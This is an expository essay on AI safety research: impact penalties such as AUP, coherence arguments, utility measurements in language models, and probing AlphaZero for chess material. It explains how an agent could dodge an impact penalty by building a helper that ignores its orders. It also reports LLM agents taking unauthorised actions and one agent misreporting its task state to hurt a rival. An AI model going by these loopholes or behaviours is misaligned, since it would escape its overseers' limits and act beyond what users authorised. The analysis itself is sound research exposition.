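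Krakovna and colleagues ran each combination of baseline and measure 20 times and scored the agents on a scale where 0 meant the unsafe behaviour and 1 the best possible. In the box world, agents scored 0 if they had no penalty or were penalized for how hard it was to get back to the baseline. Agents penalized using relative reachability or AUP scored close to 1. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best score. But the score depended partly on whether the agent had behaved safely, so a designer who doesn't know which side effects to expect can't choose a weight that way.

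### Results in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells, and small disturbances can spread.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress what the agent had seen into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward, before training on its real task with the AUP penalty.

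The tasks were to build patterns of grey cells or to remove red ones. The reward did not depend on the green cells, and the side-effect score measured how far their final arrangement differed from what it would have been without the agent. The method was compared with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained without a penalty.

On the easiest building task, AUP had 28% of PPO's side effects and earned more reward. On a version with more green cells, it had 63% of the side effects and earned less reward. On the task of removing red cells, it removed only about a quarter of the side effects. When new cells also appeared at random, it had 39% of PPO's side effects and earned 111% of its reward. A simpler penalty for any change from the starting state often led to fewer side effects when the world was static, but when new cells appeared at random, the agent usually wandered and earned nothing.

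These results are from 2020, and the researchers tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on. It is also unclear why the method worked. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern makes most goals harder to achieve, so almost any auxiliary goal can be used to detect the damage. But using four or eight auxiliary goals unexpectedly worked less well than using one, and they suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn its task. Nobody knows what the single number stood for, so we can't say what the agent treated as a resource. SafeLife also scored only damage to green cells, so it didn't test whether AUP stops an agent from gathering resources.

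### Building a helper

Both penalties measure what the agent itself could do, so an agent may be able to gain influence through a helper without being penalized. Suppose a robot's only auxiliary goal is to reach a storeroom eight moves away. Reaching it is worth $0.9^8$, or 0.43. The robot builds a second robot from parts lying beside it. The storeroom remains eight moves away from the first robot, so the penalty is zero.

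The robot programs the helper to stay out of the way if the robot ever heads for the storeroom, and otherwise to do the robot's main task by any means. The helper must also ignore the robot's orders, because the robot's measured ability would rise if it could tell the helper to carry it to the storeroom. The robot then does nothing, which incurs no penalty under the stepwise baseline, even if the helper takes over the building.

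With many auxiliary goals, the helper would have to leave the robot's ability to pursue each of them about the same, by helping with some and hindering others. That is harder, but the penalty only has to be lower than it would be if the robot did the task itself.

The inaction baseline gives some protection, because the comparison continues after the robot stops acting. If the helper destroys the box, the robot is penalized because it can no longer do anything with the box. But the helper's gains in ability mostly don't count as the robot's own. The loophole therefore weakens AUP's limit on gathering resources more than it weakens relative reachability's protection against breaking things.

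One possible repair is to drop the auxiliary goals and penalize the agent for becoming better able to achieve its main goal. An agent builds a helper to advance that goal, so the measurement should include the gain. This narrows the loophole but doesn't close it, because the agent could program the helper to hold the agent back for one step if the helper is finished on time, but not if it is finished a step late. Building and pausing would then be worth the same at every step, and the penalty would again be zero. The repair would also leave the agent with no reason to protect a vase that has nothing to do with its goal.

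### Other people's resources

Suppose a robot changes the lock on a warehouse and keeps the only key, which locks out the people who work there. The robot can still go everywhere it could before, and it could put the old lock back, so both penalties are small or zero.

AUP protected a person in the gridworld tests because bumping into them would have removed them from the grid, which would have changed states that the random goals rewarded. This mechanism protects people as part of the environment, but it doesn't protect what they own or are able to do.

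A more direct approach is to measure other people's abilities as well. Turner and colleagues mention earlier work on an agent that preserves another agent's ability to earn reward, although their own method doesn't model anyone else. An agent that protects others' abilities has to know whom it affects and what they could otherwise have done. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that agents built on language models have no reliable way to tell apart their owner, other users and third parties, or to decide what they owe to each. If the penalty counted gains in ability as well as losses, a robot tutor would be penalized whenever a pupil learned something.

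### When the task requires more means

A robot that has to fetch something from the storeroom needs the key, so AUP will penalize it for doing its job. The penalty can still influence how it does the job. Suppose there are ten locked rooms, each with its own auxiliary goal, and the belt carries both the storeroom key and a master key. If each room would be three moves away, taking the storeroom key incurs a penalty of 0.07 and taking the master key 0.73. Either key would work for the errand, so the robot takes the storeroom key. But if only the master key is available, a penalty weight low enough to let the robot do its errand also lets it gain access to all ten rooms.

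Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high penalty weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. In their gridworlds, an agent with a weight above 1 never finished its task, and the SafeLife agent stopped moving when the weight was too high. This procedure is safe only if every useful plan has a smaller penalty than any disastrous one. Lindner and colleagues doubt that this condition holds in chaotic environments. A robot that moves around changes the weather slightly, and eventually almost everything differs from the baseline. A weight low enough to let the robot move may therefore not stop it from causing a hurricane.

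### Side effects in language-model agents

Researchers have started to adapt these penalties to current systems. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from separate overseers, and penalises actions whose scores differ from those of a cautious default. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes a version of AUP in a design for agents that accept correction.

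Most recent tests of language-model agents instead check whether an agent did something its user hadn't authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* gives each office task a list of permitted changes and counts any other change as a side effect. If the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage and the agent also comments on the linked internal ticket, the comment counts as a side effect even if it is helpful. Side-effect rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the two completed similar shares of the tasks. Rates were about twice as high when records depended on one another or were spread across several tools as when the target stood alone.

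Under this approach, the important fact about a resource is who has the right to use it. This covers the warehouse lock, which AUP did not. But someone has to write down the permissions for each task, and impact penalties were meant to avoid such lists. The approach also counts unauthorized acts that do no harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) defends this on the grounds that an agent that exceeds its instructions damages trust even if nothing else goes wrong.

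Agents can often complete tasks without taking unauthorised actions. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built 648 test cases that each offer a permitted route and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. For 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without an unauthorised action. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, three models followed a policy of asking for confirmation, which reduced unauthorised changes by 52 to 71% but also reduced the share of tasks completed by 13 to 17 percentage points.

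Blocking access to other agents' resources doesn't prevent all the harm either. In *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), several agents competed on a platform that told each agent which resources were its own but let it use others. Enforcing these assignments stopped agents from using resources that weren't theirs and, when the agents could succeed at their tasks, prevented most of the harm. But an agent could still disadvantage a rival by misreporting the state of its own task.

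Automated monitoring of side effects is also still unreliable. *AgentHorizon* (2026) asked AI judges to classify mistakes in records of agents using computers. The best judge at spotting side effects, GPT-5.5, correctly labelled 24% of them, compared with 78% of critical mistakes. It may have flagged some of the remaining side effects as mistakes but put them in the wrong category.

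## Money as the yardstick in coherence arguments

Coherence arguments concern how an agent spends what it already has, unlike impact penalties, which concern what it takes or destroys. The usual examples involve money, so to apply these arguments to an AI system, we need to know what the system treats as money.

### Paying to go round in a circle

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. These preferences are odd but not obviously a mistake, since people can like whatever toppings they want. Suppose, though, that the diner has a slice of mushroom pizza and ten cents, and will pay one cent to swap any slice for one they prefer. After three swaps, they have a slice of mushroom pizza again, but only seven cents.

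| Trade | Slice after the trade | Cents left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | Mushroom | 10 |
| Mushroom for pineapple | Pineapple | 9 |
| Pineapple for onion | Onion | 8 |
| Onion for mushroom | Mushroom | 7 |

The diner now has the slice they started with and three cents less. After two more rounds they have one cent. This is a money pump. The diner has followed a dominated strategy, which means that another available strategy, here keeping the first slice, does better in some respect and no worse in any other. In Yudkowsky's version only one of the three trades costs a penny, which is still enough to make a money pump.

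The argument doesn't establish which topping is best. Three toppings can be ranked in six strict orders, and a diner who sticks to any one of them will never pay for a series of swaps that ends with the topping they started with.

### What a hospital pays for a life

Yudkowsky's hospital example extends the argument from rankings to amounts. Robert, an administrator with a budget of $100 million, wants to save as many lives as possible and doesn't care about money. He could spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people, or $10,000 on hygiene training for nurses that saves about 100.

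Suppose Robert pays for the transplant but turns down ten dialysis machines, each of which would save three people. He has spent $1 million to save one person when the same money could have saved 30, at about $33,000 each. If no other way of spending the budget would save more lives, Robert must be acting as if a life had a single price, accepting options that cost less per life and refusing those that cost more. This holds only for options that are small compared with the budget. Robert can't afford an option that would save 100,000 people for $200 million, even though it costs only $2,000 per life.

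The price describes Robert's spending, and he need not have a number in mind. If he accepts everything below $500,000 per life and refuses everything above $600,000, and no option falls in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well. Many people dislike the idea of putting a price on a life. In an experiment published in 2000, most subjects were angry with the administrator for even considering the question. But a dollar spent on one patient can't be spent on another, whether or not anyone names a price.

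Goods can also serve as the yardstick. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then one orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she had. No fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges would explain these trades. But this criticism of her trades assumes that Alice wants apples. If hers were rotting and she would have to pay someone to take them away, losing three would be a gain.

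### Why something has to work like money

The alignment researcher John Wentworth drew attention to this assumption in 2022. Coherence arguments rely on more money being better, all else equal, and on amounts of money adding up. Wentworth calls a resource with these two properties a measuring stick of utility, because what a system will spend shows what it prefers.

If the diner doesn't care about pennies, or enjoys handing them over, trading in a circle isn't a loss. When payments go both ways, they have to be added up to tell whether the diner lost overall. A diner who pays three cents on one trade and receives two on another has lost one cent, but if the diner gives up a stamp and receives a shell, the result may be a gain or a loss.

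Without a yardstick, any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gives a recipe for writing one down. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ the system's next action:

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the system would take action } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A robot that only twitches gets the highest possible score from its own utility function at every step. So does the pizza diner, whose function gives a point for each swap. The claim that a system acts as if it maximised expected utility is therefore empty until we specify what the utility function is about. If money is the yardstick, the claim can be false. If the diner spends three cents on swaps and ends up with the original pizza, then either no utility function over toppings describes the diner, or the diner doesn't prefer more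 money to less. The diner might still have a utility function over whole histories of swaps.

### Finding the yardstick in an unfamiliar world

People recognise money because they grew up using it. Wentworth's measuring stick problem is how to find a yardstick without that knowledge. Given a simulation of a world with unfamiliar physics, what program could we run to find all its resources? Like a Markov decision process, the simulation has no labels for resources, and it has none for agents or prices either. A solution would help us tell from the physics alone which parts of a world behave like agents.

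A quantity can add up without being a resource. Energy is an obvious candidate because joules add up and every action uses them, but electric charge also adds up, and hardly anyone wants as much of it as possible. A program that searched for additive quantities would find both. To tell them apart, it would have to check whether having more of each helps, which requires knowing whom it helps and to do what. A world with different physics might not have anything like energy.

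Readers of Wentworth's proposal suggested a looser test, under which a good can serve as a yardstick if the system can exchange it for other things it cares about and is never worse off with more of it. Money, fuel and fresh apples all pass. However, the program would then have to identify exchanges and determine what the system cares about, which is no easier than finding the resources.

Several goods may also pass and lead to different verdicts. Suppose a courier can take a motorway, using ten litres of fuel and one hour, or a back road, using six litres and two hours. If only fuel counts, taking the motorway wastes four litres. If only time counts, taking the back road wastes an hour. If both count, neither choice is dominated. The more goods we count, the less behaviour we can call wasteful, so whether a system looks coherent can depend on which ones we include.

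Whether more of a good is better for an agent also depends on who controls the good. For example, more fuel in a rival's tank may leave the agent worse off. The program therefore has to identify what is part of the agent and what the agent controls before it can measure anything.

Wentworth expected a solution to come from the idea of optimisation at a distance, in which an agent is something that steers distant parts of the world. One reader used this idea to define a resource as a structure that turns an agent's small actions into large, distant effects. For example, with a dollar, a computer and a delivery company, an agent can move a parcel across a continent by pressing a few keys. A program might be able to look for such structures without knowing anyone's goals, much as empowerment is measured in bits without reference to goals. However, the reader had no method for doing this in an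 unfamiliar world.

These structures would make a poor yardstick, though. Two switches wired to the same lamp give no more control over it than one, so amounts can't simply be added together. Flipping a switch doesn't use it up, so an agent could keep flipping it without losing anything that would reveal a mistake. Optimisation at a distance looks more promising for finding power than for finding something like money.

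### Do diminishing returns spoil the yardstick?

The money pump argument only requires that each cent be worth something, because losing three cents for nothing is then a mistake at any level of wealth. It doesn't require money to be proportional to utility, a standard that money and almost everything else people trade would fail. An extra dollar, for example, usually matters less to a rich person than to a poor one.

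Diminishing returns do matter when we use prices to measure how strong a preference is. Suppose an agent's utility from wealth $w$ is $\ln w$, and swapping mushroom for pineapple adds 0.01 to its utility. The most it will pay for the swap is

$$p = w\,(1 - e^{-0.01})$$

If an agent's utility is logarithmic in its wealth $w$, the most it will pay for an outcome it prefers, $p$, depends on its wealth as well as the strength of its preference. For the same strength of preference, it might pay about $1 if it has $100 and about $100 if it has $10,000. If we know the utility curve, we can correct for this, because $\ln\frac{w}{w-p}$ is 0.01 in both cases. Otherwise, we may mistake greater wealth for a stronger preference.

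A resource cannot serve as the yardstick when the agent has no use for more of it. An agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips and has enough energy to make 1,000 can waste some of the surplus without losing anything it cares about. A money pump that drained the agent's energy would not show that the agent had made a mistake until the surplus ran out.

### A circle in the argument itself

We still need a reason to think that AI systems want more of whatever serves as the yardstick. Wentworth appeals to instrumental convergence, arguing that money and energy are useful for so many goals that any system good at steering the world will want them. Omohundro reasons in the other direction. He argues that because incoherence wastes resources, advanced systems would become utility maximisers, which would then gather resources. Together the two arguments are circular, since agents are said to want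 resources because they maximise utility, and to maximise utility because they would otherwise waste the resources they want.

The argument stays circular unless one of these steps has independent support. Physics helps a little, because a system that runs out of energy stops. This makes energy useful but doesn't show that any particular system acts to save it. Turner and Tadepalli's theorems about retargetable decision procedures don't assume utility maximisation, but they depend on counting all settings equally.

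Wentworth has since given a more practical reason, which is that developers will train systems to use resources efficiently because developers care about those resources and can easily measure their use. This is plausible for electricity and machine time, but the efficiency then reflects what the developers want. A system trained to use little electricity need not want to own more of it. Wentworth also accepts that the original appeal to instrumental convergence was intuitive rather than mathematical.

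### Can coherence show that a system has goals?

Shah concludes from the twitching robot that coherence arguments alone can't show that an advanced system will pursue goals. The arguments also need the premise that the system cares about outcomes in the world rather than about its own actions or the path it takes. Shah thinks there may be good reasons to expect this, such as people's wish to build systems that get things done, but those reasons are facts about people and training that don't follow from theorems about expected utility.

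*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that this reasoning is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, where goal-directed behaviour means consistently doing whatever makes favoured outcomes more likely.

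Other defenders point out that when developers reward a system for what it eventually achieves, training works against strategies that run in circles, just as natural selection works against animals that do. This is a good reason to expect less waste. It is also the kind of premise Shah asked for, since developers make outcomes matter to the system's training by grading them. Shah concedes that expected-utility maximisation is no longer an empty idea if we know how a system would behave in many different situations. But whether the system is dangerous still depends on which outcomes it prefers.

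### Preferences that a dollar can't tip

Elliott Thornley's criticism in *There are no coherence theorems* concerns completeness. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the standard result, shows that we can represent an agent as an expected-utility maximiser exactly when its preferences are complete and meet three other conditions. The theorem isn't about waste or exploitation, so anyone making a coherence argument has to show separately that an agent with incomplete preferences will lose something.

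Thornley uses small sums of money to explain incomplete preferences. Someone offered two pots of $10 is indifferent between them: they have no preference, but will prefer either pot if a dollar is added to it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, and may still have none if a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

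An agent with such a gap seems to be open to a money pump. Suppose it has the egg and a dollar. It might swap both for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, leaving it a dollar poorer. Thornley answers that the agent can follow a simple rule of never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, it refuses to swap the album for the egg alone. It keeps the album, which it doesn't consider worse than what it had, and never acts against its preferences.

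The agent has to remember what it turned down, and Thornley assumes that it also knows which trades are coming. A more cautious agent could refuse every swap that isn't a clear improvement. It would never lose the dollar, but it could miss a chance to gain one, because it would refuse to swap the egg for the album even if it could then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. Thornley also discusses the Caprice Rule, which avoids both problems by comparing whole sequences of trades.

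*Let's look for coherence theorems* states the disputed claim more precisely and proves that it is false in general. One critic objected that, by Thornley's reasoning, there are no impossibility theorems about voting either, because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem, the best known of them, don't always hold. Thornley replied that earlier writers had claimed a theorem about any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility, and that no such theorem exists. Whether any result deserves the name "coherence theorem" matters less than whether advanced systems will have preferential gaps. On that point Thornley's argument seems to succeed, because money pumps put no pressure on an agent to fill its gaps if it can avoid losses by following a rule.

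### A coherence theorem without money

In *A simple toy coherence theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) respond to the charge that coherence is an empty requirement. Their theorem involves no money, trades or opponents. The agent acts in a deterministic world and cares only about the final state of that world.

Suppose that at every step our diner can keep their slice or swap it for either of the other two for free. The diner always swaps mushroom for pineapple, pineapple for onion, and onion for mushroom. If this behaviour is optimal, pineapple must be at least as good as the other toppings, because a diner with mushroom at the last step chooses pineapple when all three are available. The same reasoning applies to onion and mushroom. The behaviour can therefore be optimal only if the diner doesn't care which slice they end up with.

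The general proof works backwards from the end. The value of a state at time $t$ is the value of the best state reachable from it at the next step:

$$V_t(s) = \max_{s' \text{ reachable from } s} V_{t+1}(s')$$

Suppose an agent could move to either A or B from two different states, and chooses A from one state and B from the other. This can be optimal only if A and B are equally valuable, which means the final states the agent would reach from them must be equally valuable too. If a chain of such equalities connects all the final states, the agent's behaviour is optimal only if every final state has the same value. Otherwise, some less trivial set of values makes the behaviour optimal.

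The result extends to agents that are only approximately optimal, but not to agents that can't observe the whole state of the world, because the proof then fails. It also assumes there are no rewards along the way, since we could otherwise make any behaviour optimal by rewarding each step. Wentworth and Lorell agree with Shah on this point. They think coherence becomes a real constraint when an agent acts now for the sake of something far off.

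In the discussion of the theorem, Wentworth says he has moved away from thinking about coherence in terms of resources. The theorem needs only some notion of space and time, to distinguish what is near the agent from what is far away.

But it also depends on how we describe the final states. Suppose a visitor goes to room A after entering a building by the front door and to room B after entering by the side door, though both rooms are open each time. If the final state records only the room, the visitor must value the rooms equally. If it also records the door, no two paths lead to the same state, and the behaviour is optimal for someone who prefers room A after the front door and room B after the side door. So somebody still has to decide which differences the agent might care about, as with the castaway's banknotes. The theorem assigns values to final states from the start and doesn't imply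 that the agent wants resources.

### Exchange rates in language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for coherent preferences in 23 language models, the most capable from 2024. They wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving $10 or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked the models which of two outcomes they would prefer, requiring an answer of "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and averaged the answers over both orders of the options.

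They then gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, chosen to fit the answers as well as possible:

$$\Pr(x \text{ chosen over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{s}\right), \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}$$

$\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the gap between two utilities into a probability of choosing $x$. If the gap is as large as the combined noise $s$, the model chooses $x$ 84% of the time. The more capable models' answers fitted this formula better. The largest models had circular preferences, like the pizza diner's, over fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes.

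The study also tested whether models value some things as means. Each of 20 small scenarios had two starting situations, which led to a good or a bad result with different probabilities. The larger models' utilities for the starting situations were closer to what we would expect if they valued those situations for their likely results. The pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic, such as when working hard made a promotion less likely. This is some evidence that models rank things by their usefulness, at least when they answer questions.

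To find exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of each good $X$, such as lives in a particular country, and fitted a curve:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Two quantities are worth the same when their utilities are equal. If the slope $a$ is 1 for both Japanese and American lives, and $b$ is 2.3 for Japanese lives and 0 for American ones, then one Japanese life is worth about ten American lives, because $\ln 10$ is about 2.3. This is roughly the rate reported for GPT-4o, which also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If the slopes differ, the rate changes with the quantity. With slopes of 2 and 1 and no difference in $b$, ten units of the first good are worth 100 of the second, and 100 units are worth 10,000.

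These numbers look like the price of a life in Robert's hospital, but Robert's price came from deciding how to use money he could spend only once. GPT-4o gave up nothing when it chose one group of people over another, and it had just as many options on the next question.

### How much the choices depend on the question

Forcing a model to choose can create the appearance of a preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in different countries on two scales. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, the model seemed to rank the countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, it consistently valued the lives equally. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depends, and they gave one of these answers to between 48.2% and 100% of the questions about stated preferences.

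Mazeika and colleagues partly anticipated this problem. They found that models without a clear preference often pick the same letter whichever outcome it stands for, so averaging over both orders turns these answers into a tie. Averaging wouldn't detect a model that breaks ties consistently, such as by always choosing the poorer country. But ten lives against one isn't a tie if all lives count equally, so tie-breaking alone can't easily explain an exchange rate of ten to one, unless the model gives little weight to the numbers. Some of the "depends" answers may also reflect preferential gaps rather than indifference. Thornley's test could separate the two by making one option slightly better and repeating the question.

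The setting of the question matters too. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities stayed much the same across seven languages, different wordings and long stretches of unrelated software text. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's preferences between countries change with its deployment context.

Asking questions in dollars doesn't guarantee consistent answers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) gave models a description of what a person wanted, asked them about flights, apartments and hotel rooms, and tested whether the answers fitted a single utility function measured in dollars. For example, if a model values one flight at $300 and another at $220, it should also judge that the person would pay $80 to switch to the first. The answers were not consistent in this way. But the money belonged to an imagined customer, so the test measured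 how well models estimate someone else's preferences and reveals little about their own.

### Choices that cost nothing

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it had said it preferred. They first estimated the preferences of seven models and used these estimates to predict new choices with 94% accuracy on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations as competition entries. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

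| What differed between the two prompts | Which entry the percentage refers to | How often it won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A preferred outcome or a less preferred one | Preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| An explicit appeal for effort or none | Appeal for effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" as a description of the model | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome or none | Harmful outcome | 40.5% |

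The result for preferred outcomes is indistinguishable from chance. The other results show that the models could do better work and that the judges could detect it. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives made no difference compared with a contest with nothing at stake, and letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help. Harmful outcomes did make their work worse, so the models weren't ignoring outcomes altogether. Zhou and Ackerman also cite earlier research in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, so stated preferences may affect some kinds of behaviour and not others.

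This is good evidence that the rankings don't work as incentives for these tasks, but it doesn't provide a yardstick either. Writing a better incident report took about 66 more words. If a model would rather write less, its unwillingness to write more for a preferred outcome shows how little the model values that outcome. But Zhou and Ackerman didn't test whether models would rather write less, and there is no obvious reason to assume they would.

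Researchers can use a model's stated choices to test whether it ranks outcomes consistently and to predict its answers to similar questions. They can't use those choices to show that it wastes anything, because a model whose stated choices form a cycle loses nothing. A yardstick for waste would have to be something that the model has in limited supply, can use for its task, and gives up when it changes its choice. A token budget, the amount of text a language model may still read or write before it is cut off, might qualify. Suppose a model has 10,000 tokens for a set of maths problems and can spend 500 to change which of three charities receives a donation. If it switches from the first charity to the second, then to the third, and then back to the first, it has 1,500 fewer tokens for its problems and the donation still goes to the first charity. Researchers could call this a waste only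 if they had already shown that the model treats unspent tokens as worth having.

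## Pieces and keys: resources inside game-playing networks

Chess material, meaning the pieces each side has left, is a good test of whether a trained network represents a resource, because a player who gives up a knight has to play on without it, whereas a language model gives up nothing when it answers a survey question. Pieces are easy to count, and having more of them helps in most positions. Players also sacrifice them, for example to expose the opponent's king. Beginners learn rough values of 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

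AlphaZero, a system from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. It had the rules and the result of each game, but not these piece values. For any position, its neural network outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates how the game will end. A search procedure uses both outputs to look ahead and choose a move.

### Reading material from the activations

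McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained probes on each of the network's 20 layers at many points during a million training steps. They took 100,000 positions from human games and calculated quantities such as the difference in material between the two sides. For each quantity $c$, they trained a linear probe to predict it from a layer's 16,384 activations $z$, by choosing weights $w$ and a constant $b$ to minimise

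$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(w\cdot z_n + b - c_n\big)^2 + \lambda\,\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The last term penalises large weights, so the probe has to rely on only a few activations. McGrath and colleagues then scored each probe on 30,000 new positions. A score of 1 means the probe predicts perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average.

The study used several controls. Probes trained on the input board show how much information is available before the network does any computation. Probes trained on the untrained network show how much comes from its architecture alone. Probes trained to predict random numbers scored zero everywhere, so the method wasn't simply fitting noise.

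Each side's total material was easy to predict from every layer of the trained network, from the untrained network, and from the board, because the input lists every piece and its square. The difference between the two totals became predictable only with training, and was easier to predict from deeper layers.

The difference in material is a weighted sum of the pieces on each square, so a linear probe without the penalty could calculate it exactly from the board. But the probe would need a weight for each type of piece on each square, and the penalty discourages using so many. The penalty probably affects totals less because both sides' totals fall as a game goes on, so a few squares give a fair estimate, whereas the difference is usually too small for a rough estimate to detect. Training therefore produced a compact version of the comparison that matters for winning, which a probe could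 read from relatively few activations, without adding information about material.

The results were different for other measures of material. Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, has a material score that changes with the phase of the game, and an imbalance score that rewards combinations such as a pair of bishops. In well-trained versions of AlphaZero, probes predicted both scores best from early layers and much less well from later ones, so a researcher who examined only the last layer would have missed this information. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses the information in an intermediate step and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read. AlphaZero may also judge material differently from Stockfish.

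### What a piece is worth

To find out how material relates to AlphaZero's assessment of a position, McGrath and colleagues fitted a second model, which predicts the network's value output $v$ from the piece counts alone:

$$\hat v = \tanh\big(w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q + b\big)$$

Each $d$ is the difference between the two sides in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks or queens, and $\tanh$ keeps the result between −1 and 1. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives a value in pawns. These values settled close to the conventional ones after about 128,000 training steps. The published paper, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), reports the same pattern across three separate training runs.

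Two other studies estimated the values of chess pieces in different ways. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) predicted the results of 10,000 fast AlphaZero games from the piece counts. *PAWN* (2026) removed pieces from positions and recorded how much Stockfish's evaluation changed.

| Method | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
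| Conventional prices | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Results of AlphaZero's games (Tomašev and colleagues) | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Removing a piece (*PAWN*) | 1 | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 |

According to *PAWN*, the prices in the last row are probably low because recent versions of Stockfish tie their evaluations to the chances of winning, and each further loss matters less to a player who is already behind. The formula for $\hat v$ has the same property. Suppose a pawn has a weight of 0.2 and the other pieces have weights in proportion to their conventional prices. In an even position, an extra pawn adds 0.20 to the value and an extra queen adds 0.95, so a queen is worth nine pawns before we apply $\tanh$ but only 4.8 afterward. An extra rook adds 0.76 in an even position, but just 0.05 for a player who is already a queen ahead.

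AlphaZero learned about material early. The weight on Stockfish's material score was distinguishable from zero after 2,000 training steps, and McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network learned most of material's importance between 10,000 and 30,000 steps. The weights on king safety, threats and mobility did not grow substantially until about 32,000 steps.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion who co-wrote the study, watched versions of AlphaZero play each other and compared them before he saw the other results. The version at 16,000 training steps had only a crude grasp of material and lost all 100 games to the version at 32,000. The version at 64,000 steps sacrificed pieces for long-term attacks, whose strength the 32,000-step version seemed to underestimate. By 128,000 steps, AlphaZero could sometimes accept such a sacrifice, survive the attack and win with the extra material.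 We would expect these sacrifices from a player that values pieces for what they can do, since a player that valued them for their own sake would have no reason to give them up.

### What a probe cannot show

The probes provide good evidence that AlphaZero encodes an amount of material, but they don't establish that it uses this encoding. McGrath and colleagues point out that their method finds correlations, so a probe may have picked up something that is only correlated with material. No score is high enough to show definitively that a network represents a concept. A low score doesn't prove that the concept is absent, since the penalty may have stopped the probe from using information spread across many squares.

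The piece values don't fill this gap, because McGrath and colleagues calculated them from the pieces on the board, not from the activations that the probes identified. The values describe how the network's output varies with material, but the network might compute that output without using those activations.

Testing for use means changing something, which is hard to do cleanly in chess. Suppose a queen can't legally move because it is shielding its king from attack. Removing the queen to see how the network responds would also put the king in check. Researchers could change the network's activations instead, but McGrath and colleagues warn that this might push the network into states it never encounters in play, where its later computations make no sense.

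Such interventions can succeed in a simpler game. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Their probes could predict from the network's activations where the agent would walk and which way it would push each box. They then added the probes' directions to the activations to make the agent plan a longer route than it needed. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the longer route in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random directions of similar size. It pushed a box along a longer route in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1% for random directions.

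These experiments concern plans, and nothing in Sokoban works much like money or material. But the same method could be used in chess. If adding the direction for "a rook ahead" made a network more likely to exchange pieces, as players with extra material usually are, that would be evidence that the network uses its encoding of material.

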